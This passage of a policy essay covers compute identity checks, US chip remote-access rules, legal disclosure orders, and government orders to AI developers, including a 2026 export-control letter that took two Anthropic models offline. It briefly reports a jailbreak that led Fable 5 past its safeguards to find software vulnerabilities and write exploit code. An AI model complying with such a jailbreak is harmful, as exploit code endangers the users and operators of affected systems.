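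The proposal was broader than Egan and Heim's scheme because it would have made providers verify every foreign customer, however small. It was also narrower because it exempted American customers, even though an American company could just as easily produce a dangerous model. Heim and colleagues report criticism that the proposal would do little against hackers while harming privacy and American firms' ability to compete. They would have preferred checks only on large customers, from any country.

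The Department of Commerce seems never to have finished the rule. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, lists it as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. By then the Trump administration had revoked Biden's order, ending the duty to report large training runs. The identity checks were based on an order Trump issued in 2021, so the department could in principle revive them.

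The US government has since turned its attention to Chinese companies that rent American chips abroad. These companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips but, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), they appeared able to rent time on them in data centres elsewhere. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, had long advised that renting out computing power was not an export. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of such chips.

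The House of Representatives tried to change this on 12 January 2026, when it passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. The bill would let BIS require licences for remote use of controlled technology, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026). The Senate had not passed it by 17 November, according to Mint's *Nvidia flags legal risks for chip buyers*. A less strict bill from June, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department (*US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole*, 2026).

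BIS then acted without waiting for Congress. Its interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the centre will provide a significant amount of computing to companies based in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. A company counts as based there if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters there. A data centre that already has the chips also needs a licence before it starts providing computing on that scale to these companies.

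The rule sets the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of the chips' combined speed. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that this equals about 750 H100s. A training run of 10^26 operations would take more than ten years on 750 H100s, so the rule reaches customers well below the scale that New York regulates. Because the threshold is based on speed rather than accumulated operations, customers cross it as soon as they get access to that many chips.

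BIS also anticipated customers who split their orders. The rule counts separate data centres together if they share resources and balance work as a single whole, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Ten centres working on a single training run might well be counted together, but ten unconnected centres that each rented out 700 chips for different jobs probably would not.

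National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that BIS expects a chip exporter to obtain and keep records of the data centre's own customer checks, including whether companies from the listed countries own or control those customers, directly or indirectly. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that if the data centre cannot or will not supply enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a violation. This is the strongest answer so far to the claim that only the law-abiding bear the burden, because a data centre that refuses to answer may get no chips.

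Data centres that already provided a significant amount of computing to such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Exporters do not need one if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States, but they must then tell BIS each month who received the chips, how many and where.

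The legal basis for treating rentals of computing power as exports is shaky, and a court could reject it. WilmerHale points out that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new statute, and then claimed much of the same power without one. BIS also maintains that some earlier rentals already broke a rule from October 2023, which surprised many of the companies involved.

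The rule also does not revive the 2024 proposal. An operator in Malaysia has to find out whether its customer's ultimate parent is in Beijing, but it does not have to report what the customer is training. Under the rule, a cloud company in Texas has no reason to check an American customer. If Tidewell rented 29,000 chips there and failed to register with New York, the state would not learn of the rental through this rule.

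### Chips and models outside the checks

A developer that owns its chips has no cloud company to check it. Google and Meta train models in their own data centres, and Heim and colleagues want the same duties to apply to such internal use. Biden's order partly covered this by requiring companies to report the existence and location of any computing cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations a second. That is about 100,000 H100s at top speed, so companies would not have had to report a cluster of 29,000 even before Trump revoked the order.

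This many chips would be hard to hide for other reasons too. With their cooling and supporting equipment, 29,000 H100s would draw roughly 40 megawatts, about as much as 30,000 American homes. The electricity company, the builders and the chips' manufacturer would all know about them. Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Employees could also report violations, and Egan and Heim suggest paying rewards to those who do.

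Sellers can also refuse customers. Nvidia has indicated that it will not sell to companies that rent more than half of their chips to Chinese firms, according to Mint. Some export licences, as described by Baker McKenzie, require the recipient to screen remote users and bar cloud operators from passing model weights trained on the exported chips to anyone not named in the licence, unless BIS agrees.

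These promises are hard to verify once a chip has left the factory. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders agreed in early December 2026 to attach three bills, including the Chip Security Act, to the annual defence bill. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the bills, wants every exported chip to carry a tag showing which country it is in. The tag would resemble remote identification for drones and would help to find smuggled chips, but it would not identify someone using the chip remotely.

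Foreign clouds are a larger gap. BIS can reach a data centre abroad only through the American technology inside it, and its new rule concerns only customers tied to the listed countries. A criminal group with a shell company in Europe would have to disclose its owners only if the operator asked. The operator of a data centre full of Chinese-designed chips might have no obligations to BIS. Egan and Heim warn that strict American checks could drive customers to such data centres, and they want an international body to set common standards, as one already does for banks. They cite an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide have more than 10 megawatts of capacity, enough for a large training run, so even the number of sites that could train a large model was very uncertain.

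Training is also getting cheaper. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years. That would require about 3,200 H100s for 100 days and cost about $15 million. Egan and Heim want the government to review the threshold regularly for this reason. But each time the government lowers it, the checks cover more customers, most of them harmless, and gradually lose the advantage of covering only a few.

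Running a finished model takes far less computing power than training it. The weights of GLM-5.3-Flash take up about 640 gigabytes, so a person who has downloaded or stolen a model of that size can run it on a single server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, which has more than 1,100 gigabytes of memory. Egan and Heim's proposal does not cover running models. A cloud company could notice a customer running thousands of copies at once, but a customer renting one server looks like any other small account, and if the person buys the server, there is no account to check.

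## How other fields enforce orders to reveal who is in control

Officials who suspect that someone is running a stolen model at home may have to ask that person directly. Tax offices, securities regulators and police forces have long had the power to demand to know who owns or controls something, and regulators now send similar orders to AI companies. Recipients sometimes refuse to answer. Whether they face consequences depends mostly on which people or property the authority can act against.

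### The parts of a disclosure order

Suppose officials suspect that Paul Brandt, who holds 60% of the shares in the imaginary London-listed company Tidewell, holds them for somebody else. To make him answer, they need a statute that gives them that power. The statute sets out who may issue an order, for what purpose and to whom. Some powers cover only the suspected owner. Others cover anyone likely to have the information, such as Brandt's bank, which has less reason to hide it.

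The order has to describe specifically what Brandt must disclose. A demand for "everything about Tidewell" is open to challenge, but a request for the name of anyone who has received dividends on his shares since January 2024 is easy to understand and hard to evade. The order must also be served, which means delivered by a method the law accepts, such as by hand, by letter to a registered address or, under some statutes, by email. If Brandt lives abroad, officials may have to go through his own government under a treaty. The order gives him a deadline and usually warns of the penalty for missing it.

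If Brandt doesn't answer, the authority may fine him or go to court. If he disobeys a court order, he is in contempt of court, and a judge can fine or jail him until he obeys. In 2023 an American judge held Twitter in contempt and fined it $350,000 for obeying a search warrant for Donald Trump's account three days late. The fine was $50,000 for the first day and doubled each day.

Brandt can also challenge the order. He might argue that the statute doesn't cover him, that the demand is too broad, that nobody served him properly or, in the US, that he has a right to a jury before he pays a penalty. The timing of these challenges matters a great deal, because if the fine keeps growing while a court considers his case, he may give in even though he has a good argument.

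Some orders are binding immediately, so a person who misses the deadline has broken the law. Others are closer to a formal request, and the recipient can be punished only after a court has ordered compliance. The four instruments below fall at different points between these two.

| Instrument | Who issues it | Effect of missing the deadline | When a court is needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US administrative subpoena | A government agency | Usually no penalty yet | Before any punishment for contempt |
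| British share notice | The company whose shares they are | A criminal offence | To convict, and usually to freeze the shares |
| Unexplained wealth order | The High Court, at an agency's request | A presumption that the property came from crime | To issue the order, and later to take the property |
| Ofcom information notice | Ofcom, the British communications regulator | A breach that Ofcom can fine | To convict, collect an unpaid fine or block a website |

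### American administrative subpoenas

An administrative subpoena is an agency's demand for documents or testimony, issued without a judge's approval. In 2002 the US Justice Department counted about 335 legal powers to issue them. The Supreme Court held in *Interstate Commerce Commission v. Brimson* (1894) that an agency cannot itself fine or jail a witness to force an answer, so it normally must ask a federal court to enforce the subpoena.

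An agency has to show a court very little to get its demand for records enforced. In *Oklahoma Press Publishing Co. v. Walling* (1946), federal officials wanted records from newspaper publishers to see whether they had broken the wage laws. The publishers argued that the officials first had to show the laws applied to newspapers. The Supreme Court disagreed, because finding that out was one purpose of the investigation. It was enough that Congress had authorised the investigation, that the documents were relevant to it, and that the demand was not too broad or vague. Officials did not need probable cause to think anyone had broken the law.

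If an agency has the power to investigate who must register, a company cannot refuse a subpoena for its accounts solely by claiming that it falls below the register's size threshold.

In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), the Supreme Court let the Federal Trade Commission require salt producers to file detailed reports on how they were obeying an earlier order against price-fixing, which a court had upheld. It held that a demand is valid if the agency has authority to make the inquiry, the demand is not too indefinite and the information is reasonably relevant. An agency could even act on nothing more than "official curiosity" about whether a company was following the law. The statute set a penalty of $100 a day for companies that failed to report, starting 30 days after a notice of default, so the reporting order had more immediate force than an ordinary subpoena.

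In *United States v. Powell* (1964), a tax case, the Court added that the agency must not already have the information and must have followed its own procedures. A careful agency can easily pass these tests. A company can still delay, because the agency has to go to court and wait for a ruling, which the company may appeal.

An American subpoena can also work against a foreign company that needs something in the United States. In 2019 a federal appeals court upheld contempt fines of $50,000 a day against each of three Chinese banks. They had refused to hand over records about a company suspected of moving money for North Korea, arguing that Chinese law forbade disclosure. One bank had no American branch but kept an account at an American bank to handle dollar payments. By law, officials could order the American bank to close that account. Losing access to dollars would probably have hurt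 the Chinese bank more than the daily fine.

### British notices about shares

Section 793 of the *Companies Act 2006* lets a British public company itself demand to know who has an interest in its shares. The company may send a notice to anyone it has reasonable cause to believe has such an interest, or had one in the previous three years. The recipient must confirm or deny this and, as far as they know, identify anyone else with an interest in the same shares. The company can also ask about agreements on how to vote the shares.

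A notice can uncover a nominee arrangement that an identity check would miss, because Brandt would commit a crime by hiding the person who tells him how to vote. If he names a company in Jersey, Tidewell can send that company a notice and continue up the chain. In *Section 793*, Pegers (2026) calls the power very effective and deliberately broad enough to get past nominees, but notes that it does not show companies who their owners are in real time. The law firm Fieldfisher says companies usually send notices when they suspect that someone is quietly building a stake.

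Ignoring a notice, or knowingly giving a false answer, can lead to two years in prison. A recipient who doesn't answer can avoid conviction by proving that the demand was frivolous or vexatious. The company can also ask a court to restrict the shares. Under the *Companies Act 2006*, any transfer of restricted shares is void, nobody can vote with them, and the company pays no dividends on them.

Brandt would still own his shares, but he could do almost nothing with them, even if they were worth £300 million. Tidewell keeps the share register, counts the votes and pays the dividends, so it only has to stop treating him as a shareholder. Nobody would have to find him or seize anything, so this works equally well wherever he lives.

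A court may lift the restrictions only if the company has learned the relevant facts and nobody has gained an unfair advantage from the delay, or if the court approves a sale of the shares. The court can also order a sale at the company's request. The court then holds the proceeds, less costs, for the beneficial owners, who have to apply for the money, so an owner who wanted to stay hidden would have to leave £300 million unclaimed.

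Many companies' own rules let directors restrict shares without going to court. In 2013 the directors of JKX Oil & Gas suspected that two shareholders, Eclairs and Glengary, were working together to take over the company cheaply. The two held about 39% of the shares, enough to block some resolutions. The directors sent them notices, judged the answers inadequate and suspended their voting rights before the annual meeting.

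The UK Supreme Court's *Eclairs Group Ltd (Appellant) v JKX Oil & Gas plc (Respondent)* (2015) is the leading case on the limits of this power. As UKSC Blog's *Eclairs Group Ltd & Anor v JKX Oil & Gas plc* (2015) explains, directors may restrict shares only to encourage disclosure or punish its absence. JKX's directors misused the power because they wanted to influence the vote, even though they had reasonable cause to believe that the shareholders had an undisclosed agreement. A government office that demanded owners' names to drive out an unpopular investor would invite a similar challenge.

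### Unexplained wealth orders

Freezing shares is easy because a company keeps a list of its shareholders. Much other wealth has no such register, or has one that names only an offshore company. Since January 2018, British agencies have been able to ask the High Court for an unexplained wealth order, which requires someone to explain how they obtained a house, a painting or other property.

The property must be worth more than £50,000. Under the original test, the court also needed reasonable grounds to suspect that the owner's known lawful income could not have paid for it. The owner must be a senior official from outside the UK and the European Economic Area, someone suspected of involvement in serious crime, or a person connected with either. The court can issue an order to an owner who lives abroad, and it can freeze the property while it waits for an answer.

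To take property through the civil courts, an agency normally has to prove that the property probably came from crime. If the owner ignores an unexplained wealth order without a reasonable excuse, the law presumes the property came from crime, and the owner has to prove otherwise. The presumption has a large gap, because it does not apply to an owner who responds and claims to have complied, even if the response falls short. Knowingly or recklessly giving a misleading answer is a separate crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, but prosecutors have to prove it.

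The Home Office had expected about 20 cases a year, but by early 2022 the National Crime Agency (NCA) had obtained orders in only four cases in four years. Published counts of the individual orders range from nine to fifteen.

The first case concerned Zamira Hajiyeva, whose husband had chaired a state-controlled bank in Azerbaijan and was serving 15 years in prison there for fraud and embezzlement. The NCA wanted to know how she had paid for a house near Harrods, the London department store, and a golf club in Berkshire. She had also spent about £16 million at Harrods over a decade. She fought the order to the Court of Appeal and lost in February 2020. In 2024, six years after the court issued the order, she settled and gave up most of the value of both properties.

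Mansoor Hussain, a property developer in Leeds whom the NCA suspected of laundering money for criminals, did answer. He sent a long statement and 127 files of documents about eight properties. Investigators used them to find more of his assets, and in October 2020 he gave up 45 properties and other assets worth nearly £10 million. His case is the best evidence that these orders can work, but this one worked because he answered, and the presumption may have mattered mainly as a threat. A fourth case, in Northern Ireland, concerned six properties worth about £3.2 million.

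The NCA lost an expensive case over three orders it had obtained on London homes worth about £80 million, linked to the daughter and grandson of Kazakhstan's former president. It suspected that the money for the homes came from the daughter's late ex-husband, whom it accused of serious crimes. In April 2020, Mrs Justice Lang cancelled all three orders in *National Crime Agency v Baker*. She found that the NCA had based its case on unreliable assumptions and had not properly considered evidence that the family had paid for the homes with other money. She also held that owning property through complicated offshore structures is not by itself a ground for suspecting crime.

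The NCA faced a bill of about £1.5 million for the family's legal costs, a large sum for an agency unit with a budget of a few million pounds a year. Its opponents could spend far more on lawyers. In 2022 Parliament protected agencies from paying costs unless they act unreasonably, dishonestly or improperly. It also let courts demand answers from officers of a company that holds the property, and let agencies rely directly on a suspicion that the property was bought with the proceeds of unlawful conduct. The orders are still rare. The Serious Fraud Office obtained its first in January 2025, over a house in the Lake District worth about £1.5 million.

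### Ofcom's information notices

Ofcom enforces the UK's *Online Safety Act 2023*, which requires websites to protect users from illegal content and children from pornography. It can issue notices demanding any information it needs for its online safety work. The Act requires each notice to describe the information, explain why Ofcom wants it, say when it is due and warn of the consequences of not complying.

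Legal 500's *When Ofcom Asks For Your Data, Saying No Just Got Harder* (2026) explains that Ofcom can send notices demanding information to the companies that run websites and to anyone else it believes has that information, including a hosting company. It can demand information that a company doesn't yet have but could produce. It can also require a company to name a senior manager who can make sure the company complies. If the company commits an offence, that manager may be guilty of a crime if they did not take all reasonable steps to prevent it.

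These notices bind at once. Ofcom can impose a fine without going to court, but it must first tell the company its provisional view and consider any reply. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Under section 109 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, a website's operator commits a crime by ignoring a notice, knowingly giving false information, destroying documents to keep them from Ofcom or encrypting an answer to stop Ofcom reading it. A hosting company that ignores a notice about someone else's website can be fined but does not commit an offence under that section.

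Meta, TikTok and X challenged the power in court after Ofcom sent them notices in February 2026. Ofcom wanted information including how many posts they had removed and how many users had seen harmful content. X called its notice the most burdensome request it had received from any regulator and put the cost in the millions of pounds, according to The Straits Times' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog*.

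The High Court ruled against all the companies on 30 October. They had argued that Ofcom was using the notices to evade the limits on the Act's separate transparency reports. The judges answered that those reports are meant to inform the public, while the notices are meant to inform Ofcom, according to Administrative Court Blog's *Information notices under the Online Safety Act* (2026). Ofcom also decides what information it needs, and a court will intervene only if that decision was irrational. A court decides for itself whether a notice is proportionate, but the companies had not shown how much the notices would add to the cost of their existing duties. Legal 500 concludes that a company is better off giving Ofcom precise cost figures before the notice is final than suing afterwards.

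### Ofcom and 4chan

4chan is an American message board where people post anonymously. In 2025 it had more than 20 million visitors a month, and about 7% of its users were in the UK. Ofcom decided that this brought it under the Online Safety Act. On 14 April 2025 it sent the company a notice demanding its written assessment of the risk that users would see illegal content. A second notice asked for the company's worldwide revenue, which Ofcom needs in order to calculate the maximum fine.

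4chan answered neither. Ofcom issued a provisional decision on 12 August, and on 27 August 4chan and another American forum, Kiwi Farms, sued the regulator in Washington, D.C. The companies argued that the Act violated their constitutional rights and that Ofcom had served its notices improperly, by email instead of through the treaty between the US and the UK, according to Katten's *Dear Ofcom, Your Case Is Legally Void* (2026).

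On 13 October 2025, six months after the first notice, Ofcom fined 4chan £20,000 for ignoring both demands. Ofcom's *Investigation into 4chan and its compliance with duties to protect its users* (2025) records a further penalty of £100 a day for up to 60 days, so the most that silence could cost was £26,000. On 19 March 2026 Ofcom added three larger fines:

- £450,000 for having no age checks to keep children from pornography
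- £50,000 for not assessing the risk of illegal content
- £20,000 for not explaining in its terms of service how it protects users from such content

It also set daily penalties of £500, £200 and £100 for these failures, from 3 April until 1 June at the latest. They would add £48,000 over the full 60 days. With the earlier £26,000 and the new £520,000, the total could reach £594,000.

4chan's lawyer, Preston Byrne, replied to the March fines with a picture of a giant hamster, according to City AM's *Here's a picture of a hamster*. He maintained that 4chan operates only in the United States and breaks no law there. When Ofcom sent payment details and asked again for the £520,000, he replied with another hamster picture, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… spin your wheels*.

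4chan lost its American lawsuit against Ofcom on 15 September 2026. Judge Rudolph Contreras ruled that Ofcom is enough of a British government body to have immunity under the US Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act, according to Reason's *4chan & Kiwi Farms Can't Sue U.K. Internet Regulator in American Court* (2026). He expressed no view on whether Ofcom had violated anyone's rights. But he noted that 4chan has no assets abroad, so Ofcom would probably have to ask an American court to enforce any British judgment, and 4chan could defend itself there.

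4chan would have a good chance of resisting enforcement of Ofcom's fines in an American court. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* (Byrne, 2026) quotes the judge as saying that American courts generally refuse to enforce foreign judgments that violate the US Constitution, and need not enforce foreign penalties at all. These remarks were not necessary to the decision, so they do not bind other judges. They are still a strong hint of how another court would rule, particularly on penalties, because it could refuse to enforce the fines even if they were constitutional.

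On 20 October Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told a parliamentary committee that if foreign courts block enforcement, Ofcom may eventually have to accept that it cannot recover the money. She also said that companies had paid only two of eleven fines under the Act, according to a report by the political website Guido Fawkes, reproduced in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026). Four of the offending sites had blocked British visitors, and three were running unchanged. The number of fines is uncertain, because in March Ofcom's *4chan fined £450,000 for not protecting children from online pornography* had reported 16 fines on six companies, totalling nearly £4 million.

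Ofcom can still ask a British court to make internet providers block 4chan, or to make payment and advertising companies stop serving it. Byrne writes that his client already expects a block and is willing to accept it. Members of Congress have introduced two bills, the GRANITE Act and the HOMEFRONT Act, that would let Americans sue foreign regulators such as Ofcom over orders of this kind.

The dispute is a poor guide to how most companies behave. Byrne writes that Ofcom has sent orders to about 200 American platforms and that only four, all of them his clients, refused. He has reason to make resistance look common, so I find the low number fairly believable, though some of the others may have blocked British visitors instead of answering. Ofcom (2026) fined a pornography provider £730,000 in September, including £30,000 for ignoring an information request, and said the provider had put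 age checks in place.

A website that blocks British visitors has arguably solved Ofcom's problem, since British children can no longer easily see it. But if a company leaves the country instead of telling an official who controls something, the official still doesn't have the name.

### Fines, frozen rights and presumptions

A daily fine works only if the authority can collect it. Suppose keeping an owner's name secret is worth £1 million to a company, and the fine is £10,000 a day. If the company is certain to pay, secrecy stops being worthwhile after 100 days. If the authority has only a 5% chance of collecting, the expected cost falls to £500 a day, and secrecy remains worthwhile for 2,000 days, or about five and a half years. A larger fine helps if the authority can reach some of the company's assets, but even a fine thousands of times larger would not have made 4chan any more likely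 to pay Ofcom.

Freezing a right in an asset does not require collecting anything. The owner can be abroad or unknown, as long as whoever keeps the record is within the court's reach and will obey it. The pressure grows with the value of the asset, so it is as strong against a billionaire as against a small investor. The threat to the Chinese bank's dollar account worked in a similar way.

An adverse presumption makes it easier for an authority to win a case, but the authority still needs property it can seize. The High Court can take a house in London from an owner who has never visited Britain. If the only known property is in a country that will not cooperate, a judgment based on a presumption is probably no easier to enforce than Ofcom's unpaid fines.

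| Pressure | What must be within reach | Effect on a person whose only asset is a copied file |
|---|---|---|
| Daily fine | Money, or a foreign court willing to collect it | Almost none |
| Freezing a right | Whoever keeps the record of the right | None, because using the file requires nobody's recognition |
| Adverse presumption | Property a court can take | May establish responsibility, but does not remove the file |
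| Jail for contempt | The person | Strong, if officials know who the person is |

Suppose Brandt also has a stolen copy of a model's weights. If a statute allowed it, a court could freeze his shares in Tidewell until he named everyone to whom he had given a copy. With £300 million at stake, he might well answer. The freeze would not stop anyone from running the weights, however. A court can also declare a sale of stolen weights void, but both the seller and the buyer could still run them.

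Suppose the thief is a student who rents a room and has no savings. A court could not collect a fine, and there would be no shares to freeze. A legislature could have courts presume that someone who refuses to account for a copy still has it, which would spare prosecutors the difficulty of proving possession. But the court would still need another way to make the student talk.

Orders to third parties would often be more useful. If the student rents a server, the hosting company has an address, assets and a reputation, and it may know who pays the bill. British courts have been able to make innocent third parties name suspected wrongdoers since 1973, when the House of Lords ordered the customs service to tell a drug company, Norwich Pharmacal, who was importing a chemical covered by its patent. The American rule on advanced chips likewise uses a presumption to pressure foreign data centres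 to disclose information about their customers.

If the student keeps the file on an encrypted drive at home, no third party can help, and jail is the only way left to pressure the student. In 2015 an American judge jailed Francis Rawls, a former police officer, for contempt because he would not unlock two hard drives that investigators believed contained images of child abuse. Rawls said he had forgotten the passwords. He spent more than four years in custody without unlocking the drives, until an appeals court ruled in 2020 that the law allowed at most 18 months.

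## Orders addressed to AI developers

Jail and frozen shares can put pressure on anyone who keeps a secret, but governments have also claimed powers specifically over AI developers. Most of these are powers to demand information, but in June 2026 the US government used one to take two models offline worldwide.

### Reports under the Defense Production Act

President Biden's 2023 order on AI based its reporting duties on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents steer private industry for national defence. The Act also lets a president demand information from companies. Anyone who wilfully refuses can be fined up to $10,000, imprisoned for up to a year, or both.

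Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations had to describe their training runs, their safety tests, and who owned and possessed the weights. The question about possession was unusual. On New York's form, developers state who owns the company, but to answer the federal question fully, they would also have had to name any cloud company or partner that held a copy of the weights.

The Commerce Department ran a pilot survey in early 2024. That September it proposed making the reports quarterly and giving companies 30 days to answer its questions. It expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies. Critics argued that Congress had meant the Defense Production Act for military supplies and emergencies, not for continuous supervision of software, but no court ruled on this. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, and the department never finished the rule.

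### What the EU's AI Office can demand

The European Commission has had stronger powers since 2 August 2026, and its AI Office exercises them. The Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to hand over technical documentation and any other information needed to check compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and mention the fine for supplying incorrect information.

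If the provider's answer is inadequate, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model through an API, or to the source code. It can then require the provider to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

A provider that refuses information or access, or gives a misleading answer, risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €40 billion in revenue could be fined up to €1.2 billion, a much stronger incentive to answer than the Defense Production Act's $10,000 fine.

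The Commission does not seem to have fined a model developer yet, and a fine this soon would be surprising. It opened a case against X under another EU law, the Digital Services Act, in December 2023 and took two years to fine it €120 million. Developers also have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the EU market before August 2025 into compliance.

All these demands go to the provider, so a recall would not remove copies that other people have already downloaded.

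### The letter of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was meant for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defending computer systems, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

At 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US secretary of commerce. With immediate effect, the company needed a licence to give any foreign national access to two of its models, inside or outside the United States. This included its own foreign employees. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone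 and kept its other models available.

The concern came from a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's main investors. They had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. The jailbreak led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models and found that several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the exploit code.

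The government's account was much more alarming. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, described a jailbreak that could make a cyber weapon work. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) recounts his claim that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that Anthropic had refused. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence. Outsiders can therefore examine Anthropic's tests but have nothing comparable from the government.

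A second letter, on 26 June, allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again, but Fable 5 remained unavailable. The letter also exempted foreign employees of Anthropic and of those partners, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. He wrote in his letter that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on standards and future releases, and report malicious activity, according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but flagged more harmless requests.

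### Is using a hosted model an export?

Lutnick had sent an "is-informed" letter, which privately notifies a company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The Commerce Department has often used such letters to stop chip sales to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

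The letter cited two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. A regulation under that Act lets the government require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the regulation an odd choice, because the letter restricted foreigners from every country, not only those the regulation covers.

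The main objection is that Anthropic may not have been exporting anything. Under the regulations, a company exports technology by sending it abroad, or makes a "deemed export" by releasing technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States. But someone who uses Fable 5 sends a question and gets an answer, without receiving the weights or the source code. Mayer Brown points to three Commerce Department opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which treated remote use of cloud software as not being an export. In 2016 the department added that merely potential access to a technology is not a release.

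The government's best answer may be that access gradually gives the technology away if a foreign laboratory can ask a model enough questions to train a copy of its abilities, a process called distillation. Harvard Law Review responds by comparing this to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Experts can sometimes reconstruct the source code from object code with great effort, yet the regulations expressly exclude object code from deemed exports.

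The comparison fits the wording of the rules but is less convincing about the danger, because distillation can be fairly cheap. That is a reason for Congress to change the definition of an export, but a chatbot's answer is still not a release of its weights.

Rozenshtein thinks the government had at least a plausible case and separates three things it might control. The weights fit the rules best, but they never left Anthropic's servers, so a control on them would affect only foreign employees who handle them. Some outputs might also qualify, because the regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item, which could cover working attack code. This would justify blocking dangerous answers, but it would justify blocking all foreign users only if Anthropic's filters did not work, which was the fact in dispute. The letter restricted access to the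 model in general, which is the hardest of the three to fit under the rules.

No court has decided whether the order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have it set aside. *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (MLex, 2026) reports that the company argued the department had exceeded its powers under the export-control statute. Lutnick lifted the controls a week after the suit was filed, which left little for a judge to block.

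### An order that depended on nationality

To comply with the letter without a shutdown, Anthropic would have had to separate US citizens and permanent residents from everyone else. Neither a US billing address nor an ordinary American driving licence proves nationality. A passport is better evidence, but permanent residents have foreign passports and would also need to show a residence card. Many people also use Claude through another company's software, and Anthropic may know the company's name but nothing about the employee using Claude.

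Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Britain's Companies House verified 12.18 million appointments in about a year, and at that rate verifying 200 million users would take 16 years. A company with automated passport scans could go much faster, but it could not check that many people in a single Friday evening. If a check wrongly passed 1% of 100 million foreign users, a million people would have unlicensed access.

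An order aimed at foreigners ended up applying to everyone, including the Americans it was supposed to protect. Maldonado (2026) reports in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* that British lawmakers noted hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable 5 when it went offline.

Mythos 5 became available again first, even though it had fewer safeguards. Its users were institutions, about 100 at first, that Anthropic and the government could list by name. The department exempted these partners' foreign staff instead of requiring a passport check for each employee, in effect trusting the institutions to control who used the model.

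Before issuing such an order, an official should find out whether the recipient already knows the facts the order depends on. Anthropic did not know its users' nationalities, but it kept Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks. It could have searched that data for the reported technique and suspended the accounts involved. Maldonado suggests other narrow remedies, such as giving the company a fixed period to repair its safeguards or requiring extra safeguards on exploit-writing in the meantime.

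A developer could instead prepare for the next letter by collecting everyone's nationality in advance. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises companies to consider whether they need internal controls for this. Doing so could create a store of passport data on hundreds of millions of people, which is far more intrusive than a register of a few dozen developers. New York's register would not have helped in June, because it names a developer's owners and contacts but not its users.

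### Emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill of July 2026, would let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict a developer's training, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The House text defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with certain weapons, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

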